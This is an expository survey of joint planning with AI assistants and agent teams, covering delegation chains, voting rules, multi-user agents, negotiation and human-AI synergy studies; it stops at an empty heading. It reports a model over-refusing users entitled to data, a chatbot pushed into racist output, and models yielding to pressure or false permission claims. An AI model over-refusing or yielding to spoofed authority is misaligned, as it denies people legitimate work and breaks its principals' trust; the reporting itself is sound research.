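Without added structure, the team of three exchanged more messages than the teams of two and did worse. On the copper question, the simulated analyst in a team of two asked for broader evidence, but the agent could submit its answer without responding, and it gave the ninth century BCE instead of the thirty-fifth. In a team with both measures, the analyst made its check before the agent wrote its answer, and the answer was right.

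With standard errors between 0.05 and 0.07, the rise from 0.63 to 0.76 is encouraging, but 0.76 is too close to the single agent's 0.71 to show that the team was better. A separate score for how well the evidence supported the answer was 0.28 for the single agent and 0.19 for the team of three. Both measures together raised the team's score only to 0.23 and tripled the number of messages, from about 6 to 18 per session.

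The same language model played every participant. The "analyst" had different instructions from the agent but no extra knowledge, so these teams had less to gain from working together than a team with a real specialist would. A real specialist might also lose patience with 18 messages and start approving without reading.

### How intention gets lost in delegation

Suppose the host asks for "a lunch that everyone can get at", thinking of her two guests in wheelchairs. Her assistant asks an orchestrator for an accessible lunch for forty. The orchestrator interprets "accessible" as referring to diet and asks the catering agent for food that suits all dietary needs. The catering agent orders a vegan, gluten-free buffet, which the caterer lays out on a high counter. Each agent has done what the previous one asked, but the two guests cannot reach the food.

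Small losses compound over a chain of hand-offs, as errors do over the steps of a simulated plan. If, for illustration, each hand-off independently preserves the host's intention with probability 0.95, the intention survives *n* hand-offs with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is 77 per cent for five and 60 per cent for ten. For the intention to survive ten hand-offs 90 per cent of the time, each would have to preserve it with a probability of nearly 0.99.

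An orchestrator can shorten the chain. If the host briefs her assistant and the assistant briefs ten agents directly, each instruction passes through only two hand-offs and arrives intact 90 per cent of the time. But the workshop needs all ten parts, and the chance that every agent gets the right instruction across all eleven hand-offs is 0.95¹¹, or 57 per cent. The advantage is that a loss in one branch affects only that part of the workshop, so a mistake about lunch would not affect the train bookings.

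Hand-offs are rarely independent, because a vague request is easy to misread at every stage. Suppose half of the host's requests are clear and survive each hand-off with probability 0.99, while the other half are vague and survive with probability 0.91. The average is still 0.95. After ten hand-offs, 90 per cent of the clear requests and 39 per cent of the vague ones survive, for a total of 65 per cent, slightly more than under independence. Clarifying the vague requests at the start would therefore help more than spreading the same effort over all of them.

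Independence can also fail because an early mistake makes later ones more likely. An agent choosing between caterers for a "vegan and gluten-free" order will ask about allergies and not about the height of the counter. A later agent can also correct a mistake, which the simple formula rules out. For example, the catering agent may work out what the host meant if it sees the note about wheelchairs on the guest list.

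*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) identifies three places for checks: the instructions each agent receives, the hand-offs between agents, and the criteria for accepting the finished work. The table compares checking at every hand-off with checking once at the end. It assumes that a check restores the intention whenever it catches a loss.

| Checks | Five hand-offs | Ten hand-offs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 60% |
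| Every hand-off, catching 20% of losses | 82% | 66% |
| Every hand-off, catching 80% of losses | 95% | 90% |
| Once at the end, catching 80% of losses | 95% | 92% |

A final check does as well as many checks along the way, and the host has to look only once. But after ten hand-offs, it would send back about a third of jobs when the agents had already done the work, and the caterer may have cooked the lunch by then. Checks at hand-offs are more useful before steps that nobody can undo. *The Ineliminable Anchor* adds that checking each part can't replace checking the whole, because agents that each work as designed can still cause a failure together. For example, the 12.15 lunch and the 12.40 train would each pass an inspection even though they conflict.

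How much a check catches depends on what the checker compares the work with. The buffet order would pass a check against the orchestrator's own instruction about dietary needs, so the orchestrator has to check it against the host's original words. Every instruction should therefore include those words. The receiving agent can also say what it is about to do before doing it. If it says "I'm ordering a buffet on a serving counter," an agent that has seen the guest list can object.

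Extra checkers add little if they tend to make the same mistakes. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate from a small trial how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence. In some teams, that number cannot rise above a fixed limit. By a standard statistical formula, ten checkers whose errors correlate at 0.5 provide as much evidence as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent ones, and adding more checkers can't bring the total above two. If copies of one model all read "accessible" as a word about diets, they will all approve the buffet. The host would notice the counter at once, so asking her one question helps more than adding several copies. But when several people share the host's role and want different things, the agents have no single original intention to check against.

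## Planning for several people who disagree

Suppose the workshop has three organisers, Amira, Ben and Carla, who share one assistant. The assistant asks each of them to score the venues out of 10, and they all answer honestly.

| Venue | Amira | Ben | Carla | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community hall | 10 | 1 | 6 | 17 | 1 |
| College | 5 | 7 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Station room | 2 | 6 | 10 | 18 | 2 |

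In the two-player assistance game, an assistant that learned θ would know what to do. This assistant knows what all three organisers want and still can't tell which venue to book, because there is no single hidden goal for it to infer. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, describe such cases as games in which an assistant acts for N principals with different rewards. The assistant tries to maximise a social welfare function W, which combines their rewards into one number. Two common choices are the sum and the minimum:

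W = R₁ + … + R_N  or  W = min(R₁, …, R_N)

The sum favours the station room, and the minimum, which counts only the least satisfied person's score, favours the college. The sum also depends on how people use the scale. If Amira had doubled all her scores, the community hall would win with 27. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in an earlier paper with the same title, prevent this by assuming that each person's values add up to the same total. This rule is reasonable, but it is a judgement about how much each person should count, which the assistant could not have learned from the organisers' behaviour.

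### A vote that goes round in circles

The organisers could avoid comparing scores by voting on two venues at a time. Amira and Carla prefer the community hall to the college, Amira and Ben prefer the college to the station room, and Ben and Carla prefer the station room to the community hall. Every venue therefore loses to another by two votes to one, although each organiser's ranking is consistent.

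The assistant could still get a result by holding a vote between two of the venues, then a second vote between the winner and the third. But the venue left out of the first vote always wins, so the assistant would be choosing the venue when it chose the order of the votes.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. He considered rules that turn individual rankings into a group ranking, and asked for four things:

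- the rule works whatever rankings people have;
- it always produces a complete ranking with no cycles;
- if everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y;
- the group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how each person ranks those two.

With three or more options, the only rules that satisfy all four conditions are dictatorships, in which the group adopts one person's strict preferences whatever the others want. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) explain that the usual response is to relax the last condition. The group's choice between the hall and the station room may then depend on what people think of the college.

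Many voting rules are then available, and they can pick different winners. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues with 23 voters and three options, three well-known rules each pick a different winner. One gives points for each place in a ranking, another repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, and the third breaks a cycle in the majority preferences by ignoring the narrowest majority. Arrow's theorem still allows group decisions, but it means the assistant's designers have to choose a rule and defend it.

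### Claiming 160 to get 70

So far everyone has been honest. Now the organisers have to set a catering budget per guest. Amira wants 20 euros, Ben 30 and Carla 70. If the assistant averages their honest answers, the budget is 40. If Carla claims to want 160, the average rises to (20 + 30 + 160) / 3 = 70, which is what she wants.

Amira and Ben can do the same in the other direction. Suppose the assistant accepts any figure from 0 to 160 and everyone exaggerates as far as it helps. Amira and Ben both claim 0 and Carla claims 160, so the budget comes out at about 53 euros and the assistant has learned almost nothing about what any of them wants.

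The median, the middle figure, is 30 whether Carla says 70 or 160. She could move it only by claiming less than 30, which would take it further from the 70 she wants. Amira, who wants 20, could only raise it, by claiming more than 30. Ben already has the 30 he wants, so nobody gains by lying.

This is unusual, because Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if people may hold any ranking and at least three options can win, every rule for picking a winner either is a dictatorship or sometimes rewards a false report. In the venue votes, if the hall faces the college first, honest voting ends with the station room, Amira's last choice. If she votes for the college in the first round instead, it beats the hall and then the station room, and she gets her second choice.

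The theorem doesn't apply to the median because not every ranking of budgets is possible. Each organiser has one favourite figure and likes a budget less the further it lies from that figure on either side. Such preferences, which economists call single-peaked, also prevent cycles, since the median organiser's favourite beats or ties with every other figure in a majority vote. Preferences over the venues aren't single-peaked. In order of price, the college falls between the community hall and the station room, but it is Carla's last choice. Reordering the venues doesn't help, because whichever one is in the middle is somebody's last choice.

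The median doesn't depend on how far away the outer figures are, so exaggerating them doesn't change it. It also stays the same when someone has a good reason for an extreme figure. If Carla wants 70 euros because cheaper caterers can't handle a guest's severe allergy, the median is still 30.

### Learning from what people choose for themselves

People still have an incentive to mislead an assistant that watches what they do instead of asking for figures. Some standard methods pool everyone's behaviour and fit one reward to it, so the assistant ends up matching the group's average behaviour. Fickinger and colleagues show that a person can then quickly compute the misleading demonstration that helps them most. As in Carla's earlier calculation, she takes three times what she wants and subtracts what the others have shown, which gives 3 × 70 − 50 = 160. They see a similar weakness in Tay, a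 Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Pranksters sent it extreme messages, and it was making racist comments in less than a day.

Their remedy is to learn from choices that matter to the people making them. Each person then chooses so as to maximise:

w · Rᵢ(own choice) + E[Rᵢ(assistant's plan)]

The weight *w* measures how much an organiser cares about their own choice compared with what the assistant does later. Suppose each organiser first books a room for their own small meeting, and the assistant then books the workshop at the venue they chose most often, breaking ties at random. If all three choose honestly, each venue gets one booking, and the random tie-break is worth 14/3, or about 4.67, to Ben on average. If he books the station room instead of the college, he and Carla outvote Amira, and the workshop is worth 6 to him. He gains 1.33 on the workshop but loses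 1 on his own meeting, which is multiplied by *w*, so lying benefits him only if *w* is below 1.33.

Fickinger and colleagues prove that if all rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M, honesty is always the best strategy once *w* exceeds M. With scores out of 10, the organisers' own meetings would have to matter more than ten times as much as the workshop. That is a demanding condition, but smaller weights also help. In a vote like this one, with three people and three options, a person can gain by lying for a third of the possible sets of values when *w* is 0 and for a ninth when *w* is 1.

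Even if everyone chooses honestly, the assistant sees only one booking at each venue and cannot tell that the station room has the highest total. Fickinger and colleagues prove that an assistant can find the best option by watching one perfectly rational person choose, but that with several people it can keep choosing badly for as long as it acts. Their proposed mechanism carries out a person's choice only if she has not made it before, so she has to reveal her second and third choices too. The assistant then learns how each person ranks the options, but not how strongly she prefers one to another.

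When people care about one another, an assistant can also count the same preference twice. Suppose Amira values the hall at 8, Ben values the station room at 6, and Amira cares about Ben's welfare as much as her own. An assistant that assumes she is selfish will infer from her behaviour that she values the hall at 8 and the station room at 6. It will then add Ben's 6 and give the station room a total of 12, although the true totals are 8 for the hall and 6 for the station room. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, show that observing people in different groups can separate what they want for themselves from their concern for others. Their model assumes that the people already know one another's preferences.

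### Social choice for alignment, and its limits for plans

Developers of language models have the same problem on a larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's replies. Developers train a reward model to predict those judgements, then train the language model to produce replies with a high predicted reward. The method assumes that all the judgements reflect one true reward. When people disagree, it still combines their views, but by a rule that nobody deliberately chose.

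Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should openly choose the rule for combining people's judgments, using social choice theory, the study of collective decisions. They expect the resulting systems to be fairer, more accurate on factual questions and more widely accepted. In one proposal, each member of a jury ranks the same replies, and an explicit rule combines the rankings before training. In another, the system simulates a vote among a representative sample of people each time it answers.

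They give an example of how an unexamined voting rule can go wrong. In a group choosing where to have dinner, 52 per cent prefer a Chinese restaurant and 48 per cent an Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, its supporters split evenly between them and the Indian restaurant wins with 48 per cent. Some standard forms of RLHF implicitly use a points system that is also badly vulnerable to near-copies of an option, and a chatbot's replies are often near-copies of each other. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of later work, describes conditions under which alignment methods provably violate such fairness requirements, but adds that classical social choice does not capture everything distinctive about learning from feedback.

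Voting works less well for choosing a plan than for choosing a restaurant, partly because someone has to write the options. Conitzer and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say what the alternatives are in alignment. In planning, the assistant drafts the options, so it influences the result before anyone votes.

A plan's parts also depend on one another. Suppose the budget covers either an outside speaker or a sit-down lunch, but not both.

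| | Hire the speaker? | Sit-down lunch? | Keep to the budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | yes | yes | no |
| Ben | yes | no | yes |
| Carla | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

The majority's answers contradict each other, even though each organiser's answers are consistent. Voting on whole plans avoids this contradiction, but it brings back the cycles and gives the organisers many more options to vote on.

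Votes also leave out reasons. If Carla knows that the community hall has steps that would keep wheelchair users out, she needs to tell the others before they vote, because a two-to-one majority for the hall would not make it accessible. Some of them may then change their minds. Conitzer and colleagues note that people who still disagree about restaurants can split into groups and eat separately. The organisers of a single workshop can't, and those who lose the vote still have to help run it.

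### One assistant that mediates

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system, with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The system is based on the idea of talking before deciding, and it drafts a statement that a small group can endorse on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person first writes an opinion in private. A language model then drafts 16 candidate statements, and a second model predicts how each person would rank them. The system holds a simulated election, using a voting rule that near-identical statements cannot distort, and shows the group the winner. In the full procedure, people rank several winners and criticise the group's favourite in private, and the system then revises it.

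In 75 groups, one member acted as a human mediator, with some training and a bonus for each winning statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 per cent of the time, a modest advantage over people who were not professional mediators. The revisions seem to have helped, since participants preferred the revised statement to the first one about two times in three.

Agreement within groups, which Tessler and colleagues measured as the gap between the percentages for and against a position, also rose by about eight points on average. It did not change in groups that only read one another's opinions. Minorities made up 29 per cent of the divided groups on average, and the machine gave their views a weight of 0.29 in its first statements and 0.36 in its revised ones, so it did not simply side with the majority. Opinions still shifted towards the majority more often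 than away from it.

These results are encouraging for helping organisers discuss what matters to them, but they do not show that the machine could produce a plan. Everybody can sign a statement saying that some members want low cost and others want easy access, but the organisers still have to book one venue. Nobody in the experiments had to pay for the outcome or carry it out, so participants had little reason to exaggerate. If money were at stake, the extra weight given to dissenters might encourage people to pretend to disagree. The system also does not check facts, so if nobody mentions the steps at the hall, it could draft a well-received statement in favour of booking it.

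### Instructions from people with unequal authority

Organisers often have unequal authority. Carla may control the budget while Ben only collects dietary requirements. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe the shared assistant's task as maximising a weighted sum of the users' utilities, Σ wᵢUᵢ, using only actions that a policy allows. The policy determines whose instructions take precedence and who may see what. Somebody outside the model has to supply both the weights and the policy.

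The researchers tested 26 language models on three kinds of task. In the first, a model had to use the users' ranks to decide which of several conflicting instructions to follow, then carry out the ones it chose. In the second, it had to protect confidential data that only some users were allowed to see. In the third, it had to schedule a meeting by asking people when they were free. The table gives scores out of 100 for four of the strongest models.

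| Model | Choosing instructions | Carrying them out | Protecting data | Serving authorised users | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol protected data almost perfectly, but partly by refusing people who were entitled to it. The models carried out instructions less reliably when users' requests conflicted, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 94.2 to 86.8. They also protected privacy less well in long conversations, and Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. Scheduling, the task closest to joint planning, was the hardest. GLM-5.3 succeeded 85.2 per cent of the time when people gave their full availability at once, but 75.0 per cent when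 they gave it in pieces.

Part of the difficulty comes from the chat format, which has a single slot for "the user", so the models received everyone's messages there as text labelled by sender. A label is weak proof of identity, and the tests included people who falsely claimed to have permission. Yang and colleagues recommend checking authorisation outside the model.

All the users were simulated, and the scheduling results varied with which model played them. The benchmark makes conflicts easier to resolve than they often are in practice, because it gives each user a rank and lets the higher rank win. This avoids Arrow's problem by making the higher-ranked user a dictator in each dispute. Yang and colleagues do not recommend a fixed hierarchy for real use, and say authority should come from ownership, delegation or consent. Carla, who controls the budget, could then reject a caterer as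 too expensive, but could not read the medical details guests had sent to Ben.

### One assistant for each person

Organisers who don't want to confide in a shared assistant could each have their own assistant negotiate for them. Cicero negotiated in the game Diplomacy, but on its own behalf. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude models represented both buyers and sellers for a week in a marketplace for the company's San Francisco staff. NDTV reports that 69 employees took part in December 2025, each with 100 dollars to spend. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell and how their agent should bargain, and Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for that person's agent.

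VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that the agents made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars in total. Some people had an agent based on Opus, a stronger model, and others had one based on Haiku, a weaker model. Opus sellers earned an average of 2.68 dollars more per item and Opus buyers paid 2.45 dollars less, each roughly 12 per cent of the average price of about 21.50 dollars. People with the weaker agent did not clearly notice their disadvantage. This is more worrying than the sums involved, because they would have had no reason to complain or change agents.

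*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining between firms, distinguishes agents that create value, agents that give it away to the other side, and agents that destroy it by delaying or by accepting a deal worse than none. Price differences like those in Project Deal mostly move value from one person to another. People making a joint plan often have more to gain by creating value. Suppose Amira gains 8 points if the workshop is in May instead of June and 2 if lunch is a buffet instead of a sit-down meal, while Ben gains 2 from June and 8 from the sit-down meal. Meeting in May with a sit-down meal gives each of them 8 points, while tossing a coin over each question gives each an average of 5.

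A mediator that knows both sets of priorities can find this trade immediately. Two negotiating assistants will find it only if they reveal which question matters more to each side, and each has a reason to withhold this. If Ben's assistant learns how much Amira wants May, it can demand something extra in return. The mediator has a milder version of this problem, because Amira could exaggerate her preference to it too.

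The organisers' priorities may also change while their assistants are negotiating. In most negotiation benchmarks, agents representing someone work from a description written beforehand, so that person can't say halfway through that the date no longer matters. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) has a simulated user take part throughout the negotiation and measures how this changes the agent's conduct and results. This is closer to joint planning, in which Amira might drop her demand for May after learning that Ben's sister is getting married that month.

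Project Deal also differs from joint planning in that a seller who disliked an offer could keep the item and wait for another buyer. The three organisers can only make a deal with one another, and they all lose out if their assistants are still negotiating when the venues fill up.

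## Whether joint planning improves results

Joint planning takes time and attention, so the host may wonder whether she would do better to plan the workshop alone or leave it to the assistant. Researchers measure two gains from working together. Augmentation is how much better a person and an AI system do together than the person does alone, and synergy is how much better they do than the better of the two alone.

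Suppose a host plans 100 workshops. Alone, she would get 60 right and the assistant would get 80 right. When they plan together, the assistant drafts each plan and she edits it. She repairs 8 of its 20 faulty drafts but spoils 16 of its 80 sound ones, so together they get 72 right. That is 12 more than she would get right alone (an augmentation of 12), but 8 fewer than if she had left the drafts unedited (a synergy of −8).

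In general, let *q* be the share of drafts that are sound, *r* the share of faulty drafts she repairs and *s* the share of sound drafts she spoils. The share they get right together is:

q · (1 − s) + (1 − q) · r

This is greater than *q* only if *r* / *s* is greater than *q* / (1 − *q*). In the example, *r* / *s* is 2, but it would have to exceed 4 with an assistant that is right 80 per cent of the time. The table shows the same editing habits applied to three assistants.

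| Assistant alone | Together | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 64 | +4 | +4 |
| 80 | 72 | +12 | −8 |
| 95 | 78 | +18 | −17 |

A better assistant helps this host more, but her edits also hold it back more. Real people might edit less as they came to trust a better assistant, in which case synergy would fall less steeply.

### What hundreds of experiments found

In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 effect sizes from 420 peer-reviewed papers on people working with generative AI. An effect size puts differences from unlike tasks on one scale. They used Hedges' g:

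g = J · (M_team − M_alone) / SD

Each M is a group's average score, SD is the typical spread of scores within the groups, and J is a correction slightly below 1 that matters only in small samples. If the scores for workshop plans had an SD of 20 points, a g of 0.5 would mean a difference of 10 points between the group averages.

People working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.53, 95 per cent interval 0.45 to 0.61), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35, 95 per cent interval −0.52 to −0.18). If scores follow a bell curve, the average team beats about 70 per cent of people working alone and about 36 per cent of the better partner's results.

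The synergy figure is based on much less evidence, because only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. It is also biased slightly against the team, because the better partner is chosen after the scores are known, and that partner will sometimes have scored higher through luck. With equally able partners and 50 results for each, this bias would lower g by about 0.08, which is too little to explain the result.

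By the usual measure, about 93 per cent of the variation in effect sizes reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance. The narrow interval around the average of 0.53 is therefore a poor guide to what a new team will gain. Leaving out unusual experiments changed the averages to 0.45 and −0.20. Smaller experiments tended to report larger augmentation, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, although a standard check found no missing studies.

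The same researchers had published a conventional meta-analysis in 2024, mostly of older kinds of AI.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| Augmentation (g) | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Synergy (g) | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement on the direction of both effects is informative. The differences in effect size are harder to interpret. The tasks and participants changed along with the AI, so these differences do not show that generative AI has made synergy worse.

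Both augmentation and synergy were higher when the person and the AI handled different subtasks, though higher synergy can still be negative. This fits the worked example, where the losses came from one partner reworking what the other had already done well. But the result is a correlation across experiments. Researchers divide the labour when a task divides easily, and such tasks may suit teams for other reasons. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each feature separately and did not correct for the number of tests, so they treat these results as hypotheses for future experiments.

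AI agents did most of the work for the 2026 analysis, screening 15,495 records, reading 2,403 papers more closely and extracting results from 420. An auditing agent from a different model family rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90 per cent of the screening decisions and 83 per cent of the decisions after closer reading, and found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size in the extracted results. With only 30 papers checked, nearly one paper in ten could still contain such errors, and the auditor could have missed some because models from different families can make the same mistake. The researchers also checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check.

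### Planning trips together

An average over so many tasks is a weak guide to planning. In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) studied travel planning, along with analysing tables of data and writing the "related work" section of a research paper. The person and the agent could both edit a shared document and send messages at any time, without taking turns.

Ninety-nine people took part in 150 sessions, 50 for each task, with an agent that used GPT-4o. Users preferred the joint result to one from an agent working alone 86 per cent of the time in travel planning, 74 per cent in data analysis and 66 per cent in writing related-work sections. The agent working alone received only the opening request, while users in the joint sessions could add wishes along the way. Allowing such additions is a main purpose of joint planning, but a more detailed opening request might have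 produced some of the same gain. People may also favour a result they helped to make.

The study did not test people working alone, so it cannot measure augmentation, and it can establish synergy only if people working alone would have done no better than the agent. The AssistanceZero study compared joint building with people building alone, but not with the assistant building alone.

Every session with real people produced a result, but simulated users and their agents had a limit of 30 steps and often failed to finish. The table gives the travel-planning results for the more elaborate of two collaborative agents. Shao and colleagues scored only finished plans, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two columns show the averages recalculated with unfinished plans counted as zero.

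| Model | Finished, alone | Finished, together | Score if finished, alone | Score if finished, together | All plans, alone | All plans, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3% | 73.5% | 0.591 | 0.667 | 0.516 | 0.490 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 98.0% | 85.3% | 0.615 | 0.703 | 0.603 | 0.600 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 94.1% | 0.577 | 0.682 | 0.571 | 0.642 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.5% | 70.6% | 0.646 | 0.707 | 0.481 | 0.499 |

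Finished plans were better when the agent worked with a user, but with GPT-4o so many plans went unfinished that the overall result was worse than when the agent worked alone. All four models are now old, and newer ones may leave fewer plans unfinished. Shao and colleagues found communication failures, such as an agent not reporting its progress, in 65 per cent of the sessions with real users. In 40 per cent, the agent lost track of the state of the work, for example by repeating a question the user had already answered.

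### An agent that calls on the person

Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Human Tool*, tested a different arrangement, in which the AI agent runs the process and calls on the person for specific input, much as it would call a search engine. They were motivated by the 2024 meta-analysis, in which teams tended to gain when the person was stronger than the AI and to lose when the AI was stronger. They suspect that people lose performance by managing work that the AI could manage better.

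Before the experiment, participants described their abilities, knowledge and preferences, and what they were willing to authorise. The agent divided the task into parts and asked for their input on choices such as cost versus comfort. In the control condition, participants used the same GPT-4o model and travel tools but had to lead the conversation themselves.

Sixteen people each planned one trip under each condition and had 15 minutes per trip. Programs checked the itineraries against constraints such as the budget and valid flight numbers. Average accuracy was 86.7 per cent when the agent called on the person and 72.7 per cent in the control condition. Based on the reported test statistic, the 95 per cent interval for the difference is roughly 6 to 22 percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. Another 16 people wrote story outlines and also did better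 with the new system.

With this control condition, the experiment compares two ways of working together. It did not test people or agents working alone, so it does not measure augmentation or synergy. The new system also combined several changes, including the personal profile, the timing of the questions and the style of conversation, and any of them could have helped. Some participants felt "carried along" by its guidance. Tang and colleagues suggest adding checkpoints where people can take more control, though these could bring back some of the management the system was meant to remove.

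### Strategy and teamwork in companies

A program can check whether an itinerary fits a budget, but a business strategy may take months to succeed or fail. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues gave some small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser and followed their revenues and profits. Access made no difference on average, because owners whose businesses were already doing well gained while those with struggling businesses lost. The advice may be most useful to people who can already tell which parts suit their business.

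*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at Procter & Gamble that compared people working alone and in teams, with and without AI. Teams with AI did best, and individuals with AI did about as well as teams without it. As in the Kenyan study, no AI system did the whole job alone, so the experiment measured augmentation and not synergy.

In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) tested whether telling teams how to use AI improves their results. The researchers work at Microsoft, and all participants used its Copilot assistant. The 388 participants, employees of the clothing retailer Gap, worked in pairs and had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for adopting AI in their part of the company. Half the pairs worked however they liked. The others had to meet by video, talk the plan through and ask Copilot to write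 a first draft from the transcript.

| | Free use | Prescribed joint use |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that produced a plan | 93 of 97 | 71 of 97 |
| Average score of those plans, out of 22 | 15.6 | 10.7 |
| Average length in words | 740 | 454 |
| Average score if a missing plan counts as zero | 15.0 | 7.8 |

These differences are large, but the groups also differed in other ways. All the free-use pairs worked in the morning and all the others in the afternoon. A language model graded the plans and tended to give longer ones higher scores, which accounted for about a third of the difference in scores. Many pairs could not follow the procedure because they failed to connect with each other. The pairs that did follow it still averaged 12.5, against 17.2 for the free-use pairs in the same analysis, although this comparison is no longer randomized.

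In a second task, participants worked alone after training. Those trained to treat AI as a thought partner were more likely to get a perfect score than those trained to operate the tool (77.0 against 61.8 per cent). But their average score was not significantly higher, and many people in both groups handed in nothing. Farach and colleagues also chose to compare perfect scores only after seeing how many there were.

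Copilot knew little about each pair's department, so having it write the first draft may have contributed to the poor plans. A 2024 study by Chen and Chan found a related problem in creative work. A language model that commented on people's drafts helped non-experts get closer to expert quality, but one that wrote the drafts made experts' work worse because the experts stayed too close to its text. In the workshop example, the host might do better to sketch the day herself and let the assistant find the gaps.

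### AI agents as teammates

Poor results can also come from how an AI system behaves towards its partners. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a benchmark of this behaviour, with 240 tasks covering eight aspects of teamwork, such as sharing information and handling conflict. In each test, a scripted teammate creates a problem, for example by pressing for an unsafe shortcut or keeping quiet about a vital fact. The benchmark scores a model only on tasks that the model can solve alone when given all the information, so its failures reflect poor teamwork more than a lack of ability.

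Of the 18 models tested, Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, with 82.2 out of 100 when it used more reasoning. The flagship models of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic nearly always refused unsafe requests but were much worse at noticing needs that nobody had mentioned. In one task, a supplier announces a price rise while a colleague with a planned order is on leave. Claude Opus 5.5 protected its own orders but never looked for the colleague's, while GPT-6 Astra found it and saved the team £1,677. In a surgery-scheduling task, however, Opus found the problem in a colleague's list that Astra missed.

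When a teammate pressed for a worse deal and threatened to leave, the flagship models reached the best deal in only 14 per cent of tests. Their deals still earned 95 per cent of the best possible joint points on average, so the low score mainly reflects how easily they gave in. Giving in may be right when the partner is the person the assistant works for.

Wu and colleagues also compared the models with people, using earlier studies on which they had based six of the tasks. The table gives success rates for people and the flagship models.

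| Task | People | Models | Main problem with the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object to an unsafe lumbar puncture | 79% | 100% | People only said what they would do |
| Refuse to pad a budget | About half | 100% | People answered a hypothetical case |
| Reach the best joint deal | 1 of 13 pairs | 24% | People bargained for their own points |
| Notice an opioid allergy | 55% | 100% | People worked in a simulated room with planted errors |
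| Diagnose and treat fluid around the heart | 40% | 100% | Only five groups of people took part |
| Work out who caused a car crash | 93% | 100% | The models had a helpful partner |

When the partner in the car-crash task went quiet, the 18 models named the right driver in only 20 per cent of runs overall. More importantly, the models' teammates were all either other language models or scripts. The benchmark is useful for finding weaknesses, such as a failure to notice unstated needs, but it does not test whether a person would plan better with one of these models than with a colleague.

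### What the scores leave out

In the workshop example, a checker given only the price and the number of seats would give full marks to the hall with steps. To find out whether a plan served the host's values, researchers would have to ask her after the event, and perhaps the two guests as well. Her satisfaction when she approves the plan is weaker evidence, because she may not yet know what it left out.

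A plan can also be good even if the host doesn't understand it. If the hotel cancels the speakers' rooms while the assistant is unavailable, she needs to know who is arriving when and which bookings she can change. Researchers could test this by taking the assistant away halfway through, changing one fact and asking her to repair the plan. None of the experiments above did this.

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should evaluate AI systems working with people as well as alone, and measure more than the finished work. They propose tracking what people learn, whether they trust the AI when they should, how much control they feel they have and how well the partners understand each other. Their first suggested experiment would compare four conditions on real software problems: a person alone, an AI alone, the two working at the same time, and the two working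 at different times. Participants would also solve problems without help before and after working with the AI, to show whether their skill had changed.

The test beforehand matters because a loss of skill can look like success. Suppose the host's own score falls from 60 to 50 after a year of planning with the assistant, while their joint score stays at 72. If researchers compare the joint score with her current solo score, measured augmentation rises from 12 to 22, although the joint plans are no better and she plans worse alone. Such a loss is plausible, since Bastani and colleagues reported in 2025 that generative AI without safeguards can harm learning in high-school mathematics. That finding does not establish that AI also erodes planning skill, and Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their averages do not settle questions about long-term effects of this kind.

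Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and their results vary with who takes part. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using simulated people for early screening and real people for systems close to release. They acknowledge that simulated people probably show too little fatigue, emotion and bias.

### Letting the AI plan alone

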